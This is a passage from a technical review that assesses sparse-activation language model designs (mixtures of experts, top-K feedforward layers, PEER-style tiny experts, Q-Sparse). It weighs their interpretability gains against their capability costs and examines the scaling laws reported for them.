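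The medium MoE-X model was also more interpretable than the small one. Yang and colleagues had one language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and another use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on a small dense model, and the medium MoE-X did better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison lacks a medium-sized dense model, which would help show how much of the improvement comes from size alone.

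The chess experiments include three sizes, but they don't fill this gap. Yang's team made the mixtures larger by activating more experts per token (one, two or four, apparently out of eight each time). Interpretability improved as the active share rose from 12.5% to 50%. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a smaller active share makes neurons more monosemantic, though the number of active neurons also changed.

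Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes, alongside dense models with 7–10% fewer total parameters. The table gives results for the better of Monet's two versions, with no worked examples and with five. The equivalent sizes come from interpolating between the dense models' average scores, or extrapolating slightly for the smallest Monet.

| Size of Monet | Points below dense, no examples | Equivalent size | Points below dense, five examples | Equivalent size |
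|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 1.0 | 71% | 0.7 | 79% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.6 | 80% | 0.8 | 79% |
| 4.1 billion | 0.9 | 71% | 1.7 | 64% |

Without examples in the prompt, the capability cost at equal total size is roughly flat. With five examples, it seems to rise at the largest size. But one percentage point on these benchmarks corresponds to a 22–35% change in model size, so small errors in the scores could produce either pattern. Monet also runs all of its expert halves on every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero, so it doesn't save computation as ordinary mixtures do. Park's main results compare Monet's capability across the three sizes but not its interpretability.

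## Layers in which only a few neurons fire

A mixture of experts runs all the neurons in each expert it selects, so features can still share neurons within an expert. A layer can also select individual neurons. With top-K selection, it computes every neuron's activation, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers have trained models with up to 7 billion parameters that select activations this way, but the evidence on interpretability comes from very small models.

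### How a limit on active neurons makes them specialize

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use the feedforward layer

output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Here x is the vector that the layer reads from the residual stream. Each row of V_in is the input pattern that activates one neuron, and the corresponding column of V_out is what that neuron adds to the stream. If K is 2 and four neurons have activations of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the layer keeps the 5 and 3 and sets the other two to 0.

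Superposition uses up more of the K neurons that can fire at once. If K is 8, a feature spread over four neurons takes up half of them whenever it is present, while a feature with its own neuron takes up only one. A neuron that serves two features also writes the same vector to the stream whichever feature is present, so other neurons have to fire to correct the result, and they count towards K too. A small K therefore favours one neuron per feature, as long as the layer has enough neurons. If features outnumber neurons, some features have to share, as in Bricken and colleagues' example of four features and one neuron. Korznikov's team therefore combine a small K with a very wide layer.

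SoLU exerts a softer form of the same pressure, because it shrinks weak activations without removing them.

### Thirty-five small models

Korznikov's team trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Every model has five layers and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. The models differ in K, the maximum number of neurons each feedforward layer can use per token, and M, the number of neurons per feedforward layer divided by 256. K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, and M runs from 1 to 64 in powers of two. The widest layers therefore have 16,384 neurons, and with K = 8 they use only 1 in 2,048 of them on each token.

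The loss fell as M or K increased, and the team fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

Cutting the number of active neurons, K, from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or 1.032. To cancel this, the width, M, has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3. Korznikov and colleagues' 95% intervals for the two exponents allow a factor anywhere from 1.9 to 3.0. Because a model a little over twice as wide can reach the same loss with an eighth as many active neurons, they suggest that highly sparse, interpretable models may not have to sacrifice performance.

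The formula gives these losses at three widths:

| M | Loss with K = 64 | Loss with K = 8 | Difference (nats) | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.593 | 1.644 | 0.050 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.472 | 1.519 | 0.047 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 1.361 | 1.404 | 0.043 | 3.2 |

The gap in nats shrinks slightly as the layers get wider, but the percentage gap stays the same. At every width, a model with K = 8 performs like one with K = 64 and 44% as many neurons. Any formula that multiplies a power of M by a power of K gives a constant percentage and a constant ratio of neurons, whatever the data, so these constants aren't evidence that the penalty is constant.

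Unlike the Chinchilla law, the formula also has no term for the unpredictability of the text itself. If 1 nat of the loss were irreducible, for example, the penalty would rise from 8.5% of the reducible loss at M = 1 to 12% at M = 64.

### Whether the penalty changes with width

If the penalty grew with width, the formula would underestimate the loss of wide models with a small K. The paper's text gives the loss of one such model, with M = 32 and K = 8, as 1.466, while the formula predicts 1.441. The difference of 0.025 nats is more than half the 0.044-nat penalty that the formula predicts at that width. This underestimate is consistent with a growing penalty, but it would also occur if extra width helped less than the formula predicts at every K.

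Korznikov and colleagues report that the formula explains 94.4% of the variation in loss, but this doesn't settle the matter because nearly all of that variation comes from width. Under the formula, K accounts for only about 4% of the variation among the 28 models with a limit on active neurons, less than the 5.6% left unexplained.

The team also checked whether the grid of losses is close to a product of one factor for width and one for K. If it were exactly such a product, the penalty would be the same percentage at every width. The largest departure is about 1% of the product, but if that departure were a steady trend, the penalty for cutting K from 64 to 8 could change by about 0.1 nats between the narrowest and widest models, which is twice the average penalty. The data are therefore compatible with a penalty that grows, shrinks or stays the same.

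Korznikov's team don't report how the errors vary with width. They have released all 35 models, so other researchers could check this, but the models share one random seed. Because the penalty is so small, a reliable answer would need repeated runs.

### Eight times as many neurons for the same loss

The team measured the interpretability of one sparse model, with M = 32 and K = 8, and three dense ones. Much as in the tests of MoE-X, a language model described 100 random neurons in each model based on their strongest activations. It then judged from each description which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5.

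| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4 | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model has the same loss as the dense model with M = 4, so the two are equally capable, but the sparse model's neurons are much easier to describe. Width explains only a small part of the improvement, since the dense model with the same number of neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667.

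But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach that loss. Excluding the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, the sparse model has about 22 million parameters and the dense model has 3.9 million, an equivalent size of 18%. The 2.3-fold widening greatly understates this capability cost because it compares K = 8 with K = 64, which is already a tight limit. The paper gives no interpretability scores for the models with K = 64.

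The eightfold factor might also grow. Suppose a dense model behaves like a sparse one in which K is a fixed share of the neurons. Its K would then grow with M, so under the formula its loss would fall as M^−0.053, while the loss of a model with K fixed at 8 would fall only as M^−0.038. If the sparse model were made ten times as wide, the dense model would have to be only about five times as wide as before to match its loss, so the factor would rise from 8 to about 15. Developers could avoid this by raising K with the width, but the neurons might then become less specialized.

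Very wide layers also leave some neurons unused. The team reset inactive neurons every 1,000 training steps, but with K = 8, 3.5% of neurons were still dead at M = 32 and 22.9% at M = 64. Doubling the number of neurons therefore increased the number of working ones by only about 60%.

Like the ratings of SoLU neurons, the scores depend mainly on strong activations, because the team chose test passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron. One neuron in the paper responds to the colon or dash after phrases such as "something they had never seen before", just before the story reveals the surprise. At about a tenth of its maximum activation, it also fires on ordinary words such as "that" and "it", with no obvious connection to surprises.

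The paper also reports small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model. In 15 of 16 such prompts, the team reached this level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. But removing a circuit didn't always remove the prediction. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" in one prompt, yet without them the model still gave the word 90% of its original probability. The team didn't extract circuits from a dense model in the same way, so these results don't show how much top-K selection helped.

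In a further experiment, the team trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse model's layers of 8,192. The imitation was fairly accurate, with an error of about 8%, where ignoring the input would give roughly 100%. Each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron, for instance, mixed sparse neurons for body parts with sparse neurons for expressions of time. This mixing is what we would expect if dense layers save neurons through superposition, although a layer trained to copy another may not use the same arrangement as one trained directly on text.

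The grid shows the effect of widening the feedforward layers, but not how the penalty changes when the whole model grows, because all 35 models have the same depth and residual stream width. Developers usually increase both in larger language models. Superposition can also persist in the residual stream, as it can in mixtures of experts. In the sparse model with M = 32, five layers of 8,192 neurons each write to only 256 dimensions.

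### Selecting single neurons cheaply

Top-K selection saves less computation than one might expect from the number of active neurons, because the layer has to compute every activation to find the K largest. Even if hardware skipped all the zeros afterwards, the feedforward layers of the sparse model with M = 32 would need about four times as many multiplications as those of the dense model with equal loss.

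One solution is to predict which neurons will be active. *Spark Transformer*, designed for efficiency rather than interpretability, uses some of the feedforward layer's existing parameters as a predictor that needs little compute. It reports competitive results on standard benchmarks when trained with the recipe for Google's Gemma 2 models.

Another solution is to treat each neuron as an expert with its own routing score. The design in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, called PEER, does this with a router that can search a very large number of neurons without scoring each one separately. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, simplifies the design. For an input z, his layer computes

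output = g₁(a₁ · z)b₁ + g₂(a₂ · z)b₂ + …

where aᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, bᵢ holds its output weights, and gᵢ is its routing score. The score is zero for all but eight neurons. The full layer adds up 16 such groups, each with its own neurons, so it uses 128 neurons per token.

To find the best eight neurons in a group of n, the router computes two lists of √n scores. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, and its score is their sum. The best eight must therefore be among the 64 pairs formed from the top eight entries of each list. For Schug's model with 1.2 billion parameters, his scaling recipe implies 5,776 neurons per group, so the router computes 152 scores for each group. The layer uses 128 of its 92,416 neurons, or 0.14%.

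This shortcut limits how independently neurons can specialize. Neurons that share an entry in one of the lists tend to be active together, and Schug observed such groupings in a trained model.

PEER applies an activation function to each neuron, but Schug's neurons are linear. He found that adding ReLU to the 1.2-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 18.2 to 21.1, which is a 0.15-nat increase in loss. Two other activation functions raised perplexity nearly as much, while using PEER's router made almost no difference. Selecting neurons is already a nonlinear operation, so the neurons don't need to be nonlinear too. For a given choice of neurons and scores, the layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, which makes it easier to analyse.

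Schug compared his layer with two kinds of dense layer, an ordinary mixture of experts, and PEER, and gave each the same training compute. He used four budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and trained several model sizes at each, up to 4 billion parameters. He reports that his layer improves perplexity across budgets, but does not claim that its advantage widens as the budget grows. He tuned the training settings on a dense model, so the comparison may understate how well the sparse layers can do.

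Even the largest of these budgets is small. Training a dense model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so 6 × 10¹⁸ operations would train one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Most of the 4 billion parameters in Schug's largest model belong to inactive neurons, which take up memory but need little computation. Schug warns that equal numbers of operations don't mean equal training time on current chips.

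He studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. For each token, he recorded the routing scores in a layer and looked for tokens with similar scores. Tokens with related roles often used similar sets of neurons. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for the name "Max" included other names. The matches for "wore", however, had no apparent connection to it.

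Schug then tested whether the selected neurons carry facts from the stories, for example that the turtle was slow. When the model read about one animal or object, he replaced its routing scores with those from another. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the other one's adjective. The neurons therefore contribute to recalling the fact, though Schug calls the effects moderate. He did not measure how many neurons have a single meaning or compare the model with a dense one. His results show that selecting a tiny share of neurons can be efficient, but not how much superposition remains.

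### Laws for models with up to 7 billion parameters

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, fitted a scaling law to larger models, with 300 million to 7 billion parameters. They applied top-K selection to the inputs of every linear layer, including those in attention. This limits how many dimensions of the residual stream a layer can read at once, as well as how many feedforward neurons it can use. Their law is

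loss = 1.86 + (0.01 + 1.89 × e^(0.05/(1 − S))) / N^0.10

where S is the share of activations set to zero and N the total number of parameters. At any given S, the gap to a dense model shrinks as N^−0.10. Between 300 million and 7 billion parameters, this is a reduction of 27%. Wang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can eventually match dense ones of the same size, but under this law, even halving the gap takes a model about 1,000 times larger.

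The equivalent size doesn't improve at all. These values, calculated from the rounded constants, are the same at every N:

| Share of activations set to zero | Size of the equivalent dense model |
|---|---|
| 40% | 72% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 75% | 22% |

Wang's team describe models with 40% zeros as matching dense ones. Under the scaling law, the part of the loss that depends on model size is about 3% higher for such a model than for a dense one, which is hard to see on a loss curve. But the law has loss falling so slowly with size that cutting a dense model's parameters by 28% would raise the loss by the same amount.

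As in the laws for weight sparsity, the constant equivalent size follows from using the same exponent at every level of sparsity. Wang's team correctly argue that the exponent can't be higher for sparser models, because a large enough sparse model would then beat a dense one. They also rule out a lower exponent, on the grounds that the loss must change smoothly with sparsity. But a lower exponent is compatible with smooth change, because the size terms of the sparse and dense models both approach zero as N grows. They therefore haven't ruled out the theory of superposition's prediction that sparser models improve more slowly with size.

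The capability loss also grows steeply with sparsity. Wang and colleagues continued training Mistral 7B, a dense model, with different limits on its activations. Compared with a dense model given the same extra training, its average score on five benchmarks was 0.9 points lower with 46% zeros and 2.9 points lower with 58%.

These levels are far from those in the Sparse Transformer, where 99.9% of the feedforward neurons are inactive. A layer that still receives 60% of its inputs can easily use features spread over many dimensions, and Wang's team did not test whether their models became more interpretable. Their law also can't predict how much stricter limits would raise the loss. At 99.9% zeros, the exponential would be e^50, which gives an impossibly large loss.

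Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, followed up by varying model size, training data and sparsity. The capability gap with dense models again narrowed with size and rose nonlinearly with sparsity, but it hardly depended on the number of training tokens. That result concerns only capability, so it can't show whether a model would stay equally interpretable with more training. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, circuits generally grew with more training data.

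### How many neurons large models need

A limit on active neurons would be easier to meet in larger models if they naturally used a smaller share of their neurons. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparsing Law* that the share of feedforward neurons that contribute little to a layer's output hardly depends on model size. They used their findings to train a 2.4-billion-parameter model in which 93.5% of the neurons were effectively inactive on a given token. It ran about four times as fast as its dense version.

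*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports, by contrast, that larger models generally tolerated having more of their activations set to zero, although size alone didn't determine how many. The researchers zeroed the smallest activations in trained models and measured how many each model could lose before its performance suffered. Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise report that larger dense models are more robust to having their activations made sparse after training.

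The disagreement may come from the different methods. As with Frantar and Alistarh's pruning experiments, the tolerance of large trained models may reflect general robustness rather than a smaller loss of capability from training under a strict limit. *Universal Properties* also finds that the activations of larger models vary along a smaller share of the available directions. Larger models could still have just as much superposition, because many features can overlap within those directions.

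If a model needs a constant share of its neurons to be active, that number grows with the width of the layer. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, the 6.5% that remain active in Luo's model would be 650 per token, about 80 times as many as in the sparse model whose neurons Korznikov's team scored. Keeping K at 8 would then become a stricter limit as the layer widened, but raising K in proportion to width would weaken the pressure toward one neuron per feature.
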